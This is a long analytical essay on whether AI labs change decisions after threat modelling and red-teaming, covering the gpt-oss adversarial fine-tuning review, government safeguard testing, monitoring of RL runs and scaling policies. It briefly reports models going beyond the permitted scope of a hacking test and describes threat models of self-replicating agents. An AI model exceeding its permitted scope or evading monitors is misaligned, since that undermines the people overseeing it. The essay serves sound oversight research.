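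The same attachment can also lead people to keep overestimating a risk. Executives who had helped to arrive at an estimate of 10 percent, and then received good evidence for 1 percent, would lower their estimate only to 7.6 percent if they gave the new evidence a weight of 0.27. In the earlier example, they would keep delaying a release they should have approved.

This is an inference from separate experiments. Norton and colleagues never told any builders that their box was faulty, and Yaniv's students had no attachment to their guesses beyond having made them. The closest match from a real company is Vecchiato's warning, in the study of Shell, that managers can adapt slowly when their scenarios are wrong.

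### Executives facing costly decisions

People's tendency to discount advice is the finding most likely to apply to executives. It has appeared in many experiments, and executives usually know their company well, which should, if anything, make them discount advice more. But the tasks in those experiments were very different from a lab's decisions. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), researchers usually ask people to estimate things like calories, historical dates or distances between cities, and most of the studies come from Western countries. An executive can also ask for the evidence behind an evaluator's number and, unlike Yaniv's students, can spend weeks questioning the person who gave it.

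It is much less clear that the premium on self-made objects would hold at a lab. The highest average bid from builders was only $1.46, and Norton and colleagues leave open how large the effect is for expensive items. An executive might value a threat model they co-wrote 63 percent more than an identical one by somebody else and still consider the difference small next to the revenue from a launch.

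Another problem is that the people in the participation studies had little power. At the pajama factory, taking part made workers more willing to pursue a goal that management had chosen. To order a delay, lab executives would have to act against a goal of their own, perhaps with nobody above them insisting that they do. These studies are therefore better evidence that involving engineers and product managers would help a lab carry out a delay than that involving executives would lead them to order one.

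Because the average effects are small, even a small mistake could cancel the benefit of involvement. The earlier illustration of N × A started from N = 0.5 and A = 0.4 for specialists working alone. If involvement raised A only to 0.44, a fall in N from 0.50 to 0.45 would cancel the gain. A lab could lose that much if executives dropped one in ten of the hazards the specialists would have caught. It could avoid the loss by leaving the text to the specialists, having them explain their reasons to the executives in person, and asking the executives to commit to a response in advance.

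## Do scenario and threat-modelling exercises change decisions at work?

If specialists write a lab's scenarios, its executives will have to work with scenarios they didn't write. Experiments with storage boxes and historical dates provide little evidence on whether experienced people change their minds in that situation. The Pentagon's war games suggest that they may not, but a few researchers have studied professionals more systematically, using choices from the professionals' own work.

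### Freight experts and other people's scenarios

The most careful of these studies is *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The researchers ran workshops on American freight transportation at a state transportation department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each host wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The experts who took part included chief executives of freight carriers, transportation executives from large companies and government planners. The hosts told them that their views would inform real plans.

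The researchers had written four scenarios in advance. A few days before a workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to scenarios, keeping a similar mix of employers in each group. Experts read a brochure about their scenario. On the morning of the workshop, they watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need in that future. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to each other, and everyone answered the questions a third time.

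By the end, the experts had changed 189 of 343 judgments (55.1 percent) at the state department and 198 of 285 (69.5 percent) at the port. These counts include small shifts in confidence, such as when an expert still supported a rail line but felt a little less certain. The port's questionnaire offered seven levels of confidence and the state's only four, which may explain some of the difference. Reversed recommendations are a stricter measure. At the state department, judgments in favor of an investment fell from 274 to 249, so experts must have switched from yes to no at least 25 times.

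Average confidence at the port hardly changed, from 0.811 before the workshop to 0.814 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means certain. The freight experts became more confident in some judgments and less confident in others, and the changes canceled out. Two earlier experiments with students had produced conflicting results about whether scenarios make people more or less confident. A scenario workshop might therefore not reduce overconfidence among a lab's executives, even if it changed their views on particular safeguards.

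The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. The agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so nobody could skip the workshop and serve as a comparison. Some answers would have changed simply because the researchers asked the same question twice, and a day of talking to other experts can change minds without any scenario.

The direction of the changes weakens this objection. Phadnis and colleagues used each group's points and vetoes to classify the investments as useful, wasteful or neither in that group's scenario. At the port, 63 percent of the changed judgments about useful investments had become more favorable by lunchtime, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgments. For wasteful investments, 69 percent had become less favorable, compared with 53 percent overall. Random changes would not follow the scenarios like this. However, the experts' votes helped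 determine which investments counted as useful. An expert who turned against a highway project that morning for a reason unrelated to the scenario would have voted against it and also rated it lower on the questionnaire.

Experts were less likely to change the judgments they held with the highest confidence. After working through one scenario, they changed about 36 percent of these judgments at both the state department and the port, compared with almost 70 percent of less confident judgments at the state department. Part of the gap exists because confidence at the top of the scale cannot rise. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios may need very detailed arguments to influence senior executives who know their industry well. A lab's specialists most need to persuade executives who are certain that a model is safe, and a single workshop may not be enough.

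At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that type of infrastructure. After the workshop, the share of choices for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent, while the share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent. The experts read in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, which may have nudged them toward the flexible ones. For a lab, flexibility is also different from caution, because training the next model before deciding what to do with it keeps options open, as does releasing a model in stages.

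The study measured experts' judgments rather than actual spending. The experts were not accountable for their recommendations, and Phadnis and colleagues did not track what the agencies later built. Even so, experienced people revised their judgments after working through scenarios that somebody else had written, which weakens the claim that decision-makers must write a scenario to be influenced by it. Writing the scenarios themselves might have changed their judgments more, but the study cannot show whether it would have.

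### Threat models by New York's own staff

Staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, wrote their own threat models. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes how 25 of the agency's 67 employees learned Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, in 2017. Each employee started from the goal of their own job and identified the asset on which everything else depended, such as a firewall. They listed what the asset does, what it needs to do it, and what could make it fail. Then they considered the threats to each weak point, from foreign hackers to a colleague's typing error, and wrote a defense plan.

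After an hour-long class, each employee applied the method in a private session with an instructor, who asked questions but did not suggest answers. The analysis took 37 minutes on average. The employees proposed 147 defenses in total. By their own account, about a third were new, another third would improve existing defenses, and the rest were already in place. Two senior leaders reviewed anonymous copies of the plans and judged that 24 of the 25 would address the threats, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

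A month later, 21 of the 25 employees said they had put at least one of their defenses in place. The researchers did not have to rely on what people said, because they also examined incident reports and system logs after 120 days. By then Cyber Command had introduced eight new categories of controls based on the plans, and the logs made it possible to measure the results of three of them:

- Cyber Command began requiring a second proof of identity, as well as a password, for 80 accounts. This stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special privileges.
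- Technicians installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring, which detected 541 attempted intrusions.
- Outside researchers spent 24 hours looking for flaws in one of the city's web services and found three, which Cyber Command fixed.

These are changes to safeguards, a level above anything in the freight study. But the New York study had no comparison group either, and the employees had volunteered, so they may have been unusually keen on the method. One author worked at Cyber Command. The city's cybersecurity division also became part of Cyber Command midway through the study, and the reorganization itself could have led to new defenses.

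It is also hard to tell whether the employees acted because they had written the plans themselves or because they had been given two hours to think about weaknesses they already half knew about. Many of the recommendations, including the second proof of identity, were straightforward, as Stevens and colleagues acknowledge, and an outside auditor could have suggested the same thing.

Most of the writers were not decision-makers in the sense this debate uses. Eighteen were technicians, and only five held leadership roles. A security analyst, for example, recommended paying outsiders to look for flaws. Within a week, six participants had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities, and leaders used it to track the work. Leaders therefore backed defenses that their staff had devised, much as they would in a lab where specialists write the threat models and executives respond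 to them.

Cyber Command also had little reason to resist, since better security is its purpose and nobody had to give up a product launch. Of the five employees who did not make the method part of their routine, four said they were too busy with urgent tasks. A lab's security team would probably respond to such an exercise much as New York's did, but a chief executive would have more reason to resist if the exercise pointed toward postponing a release.

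### Clients who build a model of their own problem

Group model building gives clients more control over the content than either of these exercises. People with a shared problem, such as a recession that they fear will hurt their company's profits, meet a facilitator to build a simulation of it. They say which factors matter and how these affect one another, and the facilitator draws a link only when everyone agrees. Specialists often turn the resulting diagram into equations so the group can test different policies.

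In *Group Model Building*, an early version of a review they later expanded, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom collected 81 group model-building projects. They left out ready-made simulators that managers only operate, because they thought clients participate only if they can change a model's structure. Most participants, apart from students in training projects, were line managers. Clients gained insight in 67 of the 71 projects whose reports covered it. Organizations changed something in 33 of the 64 projects that dealt with real problems, or about half. The 2002 version covered 107 projects and found a similar share, with results implemented in 42 of 84.

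People therefore seem to learn something from almost every project but act on only about half. The true share could be higher, since only three of the 81 reports said outright that nothing had changed, and many authors wrote theirs immediately after the project. It could also be lower, because unsuccessful projects are less likely to reach a journal. In more than three quarters of the projects, the evidence came mostly from what clients said individually or in group discussions, and both clients and consultants have reasons to play down a failure.

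The failures are more informative than the average result. In two projects, the model implied changing how the organization rewarded people, and managers were slow to do so. In two others, managers agreed with the analysis of the problem but decided not to back the conclusions. People who emphasize incentives would expect this. Another project supports involving managers. Its participants thought their diagrams pointed to solutions, but the managers, who had not helped build the model, did not carry them out because they thought it left out some relevant aspects. They may have been right, but if they had taken part, the group could have added what was missing.

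Rouwette and colleagues also contrast these projects with studies of ready-made simulators, which found only modest changes in how people understood a problem. This is some evidence that building a model works better than receiving one. However, the simulator studies tested what people had learned, while most reports on the model-building projects relied on what clients said about themselves. The people who built models also spent longer on the work and were more often dealing with an urgent problem of their own.

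Building a full simulation seemed to take at least 13 to 18 hours of each client's time, which is a lot to ask of a lab's chief executive for one threat model.

In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (2016), Scott, Cavana and Cameron counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments. They still wanted more studies of several cases at once, more research in real organizations and more objective measures to supplement surveys. In *Interpersonal Success Factors for Strategy Implementation* (2018), they suggest that group model building may work partly through the IKEA effect that Norton and colleagues measured.

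A controlled comparison can test whether a method works without testing whether having a share in the writing is the reason. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, for example, compared 13 groups that used group model building with 13 that did not. The method gives participants a share in the writing, but it also provides a facilitator, a diagram and a more orderly discussion, and any of these could help a group.

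Gerrits et al. (2017) came closer to isolating the effect of authorship in an experiment at a public organization. They tried two shortcuts. The client, instead of an expert, made the preliminary model, and the participants were more alike than the method recommends. The shortcuts worsened most outcomes, and Gerrits et al. advise against them. If ownership were the main reason the method works, a first draft by the client should have helped. Perhaps it did, but the lack of variety in the group did more harm. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it made both changes together.

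### When leaders replace the scenario or ignore it

Decision-makers who write their own scenarios may also leave out futures they find unrealistic. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by González and Heracleous of one such case at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a 20-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of private companies and other countries' space programs. Many of the center's leaders thought it unrealistic that companies would fly people into space. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, built around destinations in space, as the center's plans had long been.

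Companies have since carried astronauts into orbit, so the outsiders noticed something that the leaders dismissed. In terms of N × A, having the leaders write the scenarios lowered N, and a higher A would have helped little because those scenarios called for so little change.

The rejected scenarios still seem to have had some influence. One had described the center as an "integrator" that would link NASA with companies and foreign partners. Leaders began to take up this idea during and after the retreat, and the center later formed partnerships with industry and appointed a chief technologist. But private spaceflight was becoming harder to ignore by then, so the center might have made these changes without the scenario. The study also draws on the experience of an author who had worked at NASA for more than three decades, and it doesn't compare the center with a similar organization.

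Leaders can also accept a scenario and carry on as before. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Wade and others of what 24 large Australian companies had published about their climate scenarios. Many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some reported a concrete change in their investments, business model or risk management. Some companies rely on consultants for their scenarios, and Wade and colleagues think they may miss a chance to learn as a result. Public reports may leave out decisions that companies prefer to keep private, but the pattern fits the theory of decoupling.

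The European Environment Agency, which reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning, also found that well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy. Some contain information that policymakers don't need. Others lack the support of influential people, or have no established role in the organization meant to use them. Having a decision-maker help write a scenario could fix the first two problems, but would not by itself give the scenario a role in the organization's decisions.

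### The missing comparison

| Study | Who wrote | Who took part | What the researchers measured | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phadnis and colleagues | The research team | Freight executives and planners | Recommendations and confidence, before and after | 55 percent of judgments at a state department and 70 percent at a port |
| Stevens and colleagues | Cyber Command staff, guided by an instructor | The same staff, mostly technicians | Staff reports after 30 days, controls and logs after 120 | 21 of 25 reported adding a defense, and the city introduced eight categories of controls |
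| Rouwette and colleagues | Clients, with facilitators | Mostly line managers | Mainly clients' own accounts | Organizations made changes in about half of the projects on real problems |
| Gerrits et al. | The client made the first draft in place of an expert | Members of a public organization | Effects on individuals and on the group | Most outcomes were worse, but the group was also less varied |
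| NASA study in Chermack and colleagues | A team outside the leadership, then the leaders | The center's leaders | An insider's account of the center's strategy | Leaders rejected the scenarios, then took up one of the ideas |

None of these studies compared what decision-makers did after writing a scenario with what others did after being given the same one. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of writing a scenario from the effect of spending time on it.

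Such an experiment could borrow from the one in which pairs of students bid for each other's Lego sets. Researchers would pair managers with similar jobs and toss a coin to decide which one helps specialists write a scenario. The other would receive the same text and get as much time to question the specialists as the first had spent writing. For the next year, the researchers would record what each manager funded, delayed or canceled. Because both had the same text, N would be the same, and any difference in their decisions would come from A. Independent experts could also test whether managers make the text worse by comparing it with a version the specialists wrote alone, without being told which is which.

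The frontier labs make too few major decisions to run this experiment themselves. If authorship raised A from 0.4 to 0.6, researchers would need almost 100 decisions from each group of managers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If it raised A only to 0.44, they would need about 2,400 from each group. They would have to start with organizations that make many smaller decisions, such as whether to pay for another test or fix a known weakness. The results might not carry over to decisions about releases.

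## What internal and external red teams each change

Labs may be unable to test who should write a scenario, but they already use red teams to attack what others have written or built. A red team doesn't decide on a release and usually doesn't write the official assessment. It can still raise the chance that a lab notices a hazard (N), and executives may find a demonstrated flaw harder to ignore than a written description of one. Internal red teams tend to see more of a system and have longer to study it. External red teams can be blunt without risking a promotion, but the lab usually decides what they may look at.

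### Assigned and sincere dissent

Long before AI labs had red teams, psychologists studied the devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the favored plan. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion started.

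The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The others knew that the first privately agreed with the assigned position and that the second disagreed with it, but they did not know the third's view. The arguments were identical (Spirituality & Health, *How to Make the Best Decisions*, 2018). The sincere dissenter did better than all three devil's advocates on the number and quality of solutions people came up with.

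The advocate who privately agreed is the most relevant to a lab. Listeners knew that this person believed every argument, but the assigned role still made the arguments less stimulating. An employee who sincerely fears a model might have the same problem after joining the red team, because colleagues can treat the warning as part of the job. In an earlier experiment by Nemeth's group, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

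Schwenk's finding and Nemeth's are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic but worse than a colleague who believes the objection. But Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas, and a group can produce many new ideas without changing its plan.

Hiring outsiders does not ensure sincere criticism, since a contractor paid to attack a model is also doing an assigned job. Sincerity matters much less when a tester can show that a safeguard fails, because the lab can repeat the test. It matters more for judgments that nobody can check by repeating a test, such as whether a threat model leaves out a plausible attacker.

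Sincere dissent can also hurt the dissenter. Nemeth writes in Spirituality & Health that people want the benefits of dissent without the conflict and dislike it causes between team members. This is only indirect evidence about AI labs, where nobody has measured how objecting affects an employee's career. But it suggests that assigned dissent has an advantage, because colleagues may resent an objection less when raising it is somebody's job. A lab could therefore hear more objections from an official red team than from staff who volunteer them, but take each one less seriously.

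### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The best-documented case of a lab taking outside advice began with an attack by its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download and train further. OpenAI could not add safeguards to downloaded copies or recall them, so before the release it had to work out what an attacker might train the models to do.

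OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which staff played an attacker with technical skill, good data and a large computing budget. They trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these copies did not reach the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

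An outside team would have struggled to do this work because it relied on OpenAI's own training system. OpenAI instead asked outside reviewers to criticize the method, namely METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received unpublished details of the training data and a draft of the paper describing the method, and had one hour to question its authors. The results they saw at this stage came from o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model that had gone through similar training.

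OpenAI also set the scope. According to METR, a recommendation qualified if it was relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned either extra tests or better ways to draw out the model's dangerous capabilities, and was feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards. For gpt-oss, METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights (the numbers that make up the model). It has since judged a lab's conclusions as well as its methods in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

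The scope also fixed the threat model. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI's definition allowed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI therefore controlled the scenario and the conclusion, and the outsiders could improve only the evidence connecting them.

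### How much of the advice OpenAI took

METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 of them as urgent. OpenAI researchers and the Safety Advisory Group both received them, so the advice reached the people who would judge the model's risk level. By METR's account, OpenAI said it had adopted 9. METR's own table counts 8:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
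| Drawing out the model's capabilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

The missing one is probably the urgent request for clear threshold criteria, which METR classed as only partly addressed.

OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. These totals do not quite fit METR's count of 17 recommendations from its own review, 6 of them urgent. Subtracting METR's figures leaves the other reviewers with 5 recommendations in total but 6 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests or labeled their urgency differently, so the exact fractions deserve little weight. In both counts, though, OpenAI acted on most of the urgent recommendations and few of the others (3 of 11 in METR's table and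 2 of 10 in OpenAI's).

Several of the urgent requests concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which models find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o3, had beaten human experts on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's risk rating could depend heavily on this one test. METR asked OpenAI to check how reliable the test was and to train the attacking copies on more similar material. OpenAI did both, and added a new test built from 52 laboratory procedures that are not available online.

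The check on ProtocolQA unexpectedly made the models look less dangerous. METR reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. An outside reviewer had asked for this check, which could have revealed an error in either direction, even though outside reviewers may have reasons to exaggerate risk.

Most of the other urgent requests were about what OpenAI reported. METR wanted OpenAI to state what resources it assumed an attacker would have, show how scores rose with more attempts, and separate the questions a model refused to answer from those it got wrong. These changes improved the evidence, but they belong to the two lowest levels of change, wording and tests. The scope left little room for higher-level changes. METR suggested one safeguard, which it marked as low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

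The count leaves out any advice that the 14-day limit discouraged. Reviewers who know the limit will not spend time proposing a six-month study, so a lab can accept half of the advice it receives without hearing the advice that would have delayed it most. The count also doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the recommendations. For example, writing 52 procedures and testing 12 experts on them is a lot of work for 14 business days, so OpenAI may have started before it received the recommendations.

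### What OpenAI refused

OpenAI published its reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to give the model several attempts and count the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating everything.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold criteria because it captures real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its others missed, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
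- The last was a comparison with closed models that would treat refusals as failures. OpenAI thought it would reveal little, because closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions it used.

METR considered all six of its own urgent requests at least partly addressed, so these three presumably came from the other reviewers. OpenAI's reasons are plausible, and the dispute over ProtocolQA was a real disagreement between experts. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for refusing the eight less urgent recommendations, although METR says OpenAI gave it reasons for rejecting the ones METR had made.

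METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

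This recommendation would have limited OpenAI's discretion most. If outsiders had known the thresholds in advance, they could have checked the final rating against them. Without the thresholds, outsiders could improve each test but not say what the results should lead to. Not knowing the thresholds also made it hard to judge OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a year later.

Internal staff also made the final judgment on whether gpt-oss would add to the danger from models that were already available. OpenAI had SecureBio compare an attacking copy with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model, and the copy generally did better. OpenAI then ran its own tests on two open models released in the meantime, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. It found them competitive with the attacking copy and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier. That may well be right, but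 the result that supported the release came from OpenAI itself, after the outside result had pointed toward more risk.

OpenAI also had some control over METR's account, because a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says it kept its conclusions but removed one reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. The deleted passage was about the threshold criteria.

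### Testing by the UK and US governments

Government testers have more access than the gpt-oss reviewers had, and labs report larger changes after government testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine models under voluntary agreements with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

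The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 that August. Its testers met OpenAI staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some reports led OpenAI to fix the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI strengthened a prototype after each test, and the institute then tested it again.

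According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers before it deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of problems. The institutes also pointed out where its threat models might need more evidence. This feedback comes closest to outsiders influencing a scenario, but Anthropic does not say whether it revised any scenarios.

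These are changes to safeguards, one level above any change METR obtained for gpt-oss. Executives have little reason to resist fixing a flaw that engineers can repair in a day. Neither company reports delaying a release because of the institutes' findings.

Both labs say that deeper access helped. They gave the institutes prototypes of safeguards, models with some protections removed, and internal policy documents. OpenAI acknowledges that this access let the UK testers find failures that would have been much harder for attackers to find without it. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute does not receive information about how leading models are trained and has no regulatory power. When its testers show that a safeguard is weak, the company decides what to do about it.

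The labs wrote these accounts themselves, published them on the same day and had a strong incentive to present the work as a success. NIST, the US standards agency, credits CAISI's evaluations with "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the labs' posts for the details. The UK institute's measurements are somewhat better evidence. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to defeat a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. The labs were also strengthening their safeguards for other reasons, so the institute cannot take credit for all of the improvement.

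### Who hears the result

| | OpenAI's own testers | Reviewers of gpt-oss | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, training system and internal data | A draft, details of the data and results from an older model | Prototype safeguards, less protected models and internal documents |
| Time | Can work throughout development | One review, with a 14-day limit on changes | Months, with weekly or daily contact at busy times |
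| Permitted scope | Can extend to a model's fitness for release | How OpenAI tested for two kinds of risk | Mainly safeguards and security flaws in the cases the labs describe |
| Candor | Private, unless the company publishes | Public, after OpenAI's approval | Partly public, with much kept for governments and companies |
| Career risk | Pay, promotion and colleagues' goodwill | Future access and work | Little direct risk, though a lab may be a future employer |
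| Who hears | Managers who can change or stop a release | Researchers and the Safety Advisory Group | The lab's technical staff and some government agencies |

The entries on career risk are the least certain, because they are inferred from who employs the testers rather than from any study of how testers behave. The Star reports that many of the UK institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, which suggests that money from a lab does not strongly influence them. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. But staff who could earn that much at a lab may want to go back.

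The biggest change in these cases followed internal testing. OpenAI dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, a decision Jackson calls "seemingly unilateral". The researchers could compare the model with its predecessor before release, and they warned people who had the authority to act. None of the outside tests described here led a lab to cancel a release.

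This does not show that internal testers have more influence in general. OpenAI had excluded the question of release from METR's review, so METR had no chance to change that decision. Rejected internal warnings are also harder to count. METR could publish a table showing that OpenAI had left nine of METR's recommendations unimplemented or only partly addressed, but no lab publishes a similar count for its own staff. Internal warnings tend to become public if the company acts on them or somebody leaks them, and executives may have heard and rejected many others.

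Giving outside red teamers the same access as employees may combine the advantages of internal and external teams. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who found that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began in July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors those runs for its most capable models. The exercise may not have caused the change, because OpenAI was already revising its monitoring while the researchers were there and was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face and the warning about Astra in the same weeks.

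Results can also take time to reach the right person. On August 3, 2026, the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test that began on July 25. OpenAI then promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents. This changed how the company handles outside tests, not how it safeguards or releases models. Reporting speed still matters for release decisions, because a warning that arrives after a launch is of little use to those deciding whether to launch.

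Researchers whom no lab has invited have an even harder time. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that labs need effective channels for outsiders to report flaws quickly and safely, and that policymakers should hear about the flaws too. It mentions that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged weakness related to hacking. If so, a reported flaw did affect a release, but only because it reached a government that could act without the lab's agreement.

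## Have threat models written outside the labs changed lab decisions?

A lab that dislikes an outsider's threat model can call it implausible, because the catastrophe it describes has not happened. The outsider cannot demonstrate it to the lab's engineers the way a researcher can demonstrate a flaw. Even so, labs' safety policies now contain many ideas that outsiders also put forward.

The outsiders may have influenced the labs, or both may have thought of the same thing. An outside text has a good claim to have changed a lab's decision if it meets four conditions:

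- The outsiders wrote it before the lab acted.
- The lab cites it, or copies something distinctive from it.
- The lab then departs from its plans, or treats two models differently because of it.
- No rival explanation, such as an incident, political pressure or the staff's own earlier views, fits the facts as well.

When a lab copies a threat model into its policy, only the wording changes until the policy alters a test, a safeguard or a release. The conditions will miss some real influence, since an executive may cancel a project because of a scenario and never tell anyone why. But outsiders have no good reason to believe that a text influenced a lab if it doesn't meet the conditions.

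### Thresholds tied to safeguards

The capability threshold is the best candidate for an outside idea that changed lab decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, released on September 26, 2023 by METR (then called ARC Evals), proposed that a lab state in advance which model abilities its current protections could not handle, and stop scaling up if a model reached them before the protections improved.

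ARC Evals illustrated the idea with two threat models. In the first, a model guides would-be terrorists through making a biological weapon. A lab that could not prevent this would have to keep the model from all users, including its own staff. A lab that could not protect the model from theft would have to avoid developing others like it. In the second, AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles, perhaps after a hostile government has deliberately released them.

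Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, a week before ARC Evals published anything, so by public dates the outside text fails the first condition. But Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were developing. In its announcement, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a topic page on a forum where much of the debate took place, also describes ARC Evals as proposing the policies and Anthropic as implementing them. The outside idea therefore probably came first, in unpublished drafts and conversations.

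The two texts match closely:

| What ARC Evals wanted a policy to cover | What Anthropic's first policy contained |
|---|---|
| Limits: abilities that would make further scaling unsafe | A level called ASL-3, for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeed at half of a set of autonomy tasks |
| Protections | Security against theft before training such a model, and red-teaming by experts before deploying it |
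| Evaluation | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months |
| Response | A pause in training if the protections are not ready |
| Accountability | Board approval for changes to the policy, and quarterly reports from a Responsible Scaling Officer |

Some of the influence may have run from Anthropic to ARC Evals, because the two organizations were working together. The origin of the autonomy tests is easier to trace, since ARC Evals specialized in testing whether models could replicate on their own, and Anthropic developed its tests in consultation with ARC Evals and Christiano. Other parts of the policy came from elsewhere. Anthropic modeled its safety levels loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens, and it had tested a model for biological risks before either text appeared.

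The third condition requires a decision, and Anthropic made one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and Claude Sonnet 4 without them. This change in safeguards followed the logic of the 2023 framework. Even the clause that required Anthropic to act without proof of danger had a forerunner in ARC Evals' question about which observations would show that further scaling "is (or strongly might be)" unsafe.

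However, the danger that triggered the protections was biological weapons, which Anthropic was already studying, rather than the self-replicating agents that ARC Evals knew best. The outsiders seem to have contributed the idea of tying safeguards to test results more than the threat model. A lab could have worried about biological weapons for years without committing to act at a particular test score.

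ARC Evals expected more than one developer to adopt such a policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These later cases are weaker evidence of outside influence because each lab could have copied a competitor instead of following an evaluator's proposal.

### What the labs left out

The labs did not keep all their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. By July 2026 its policy instead called for a strong argument that catastrophe remained unlikely, and Anthropic did not promise to meet this standard if other developers did not.

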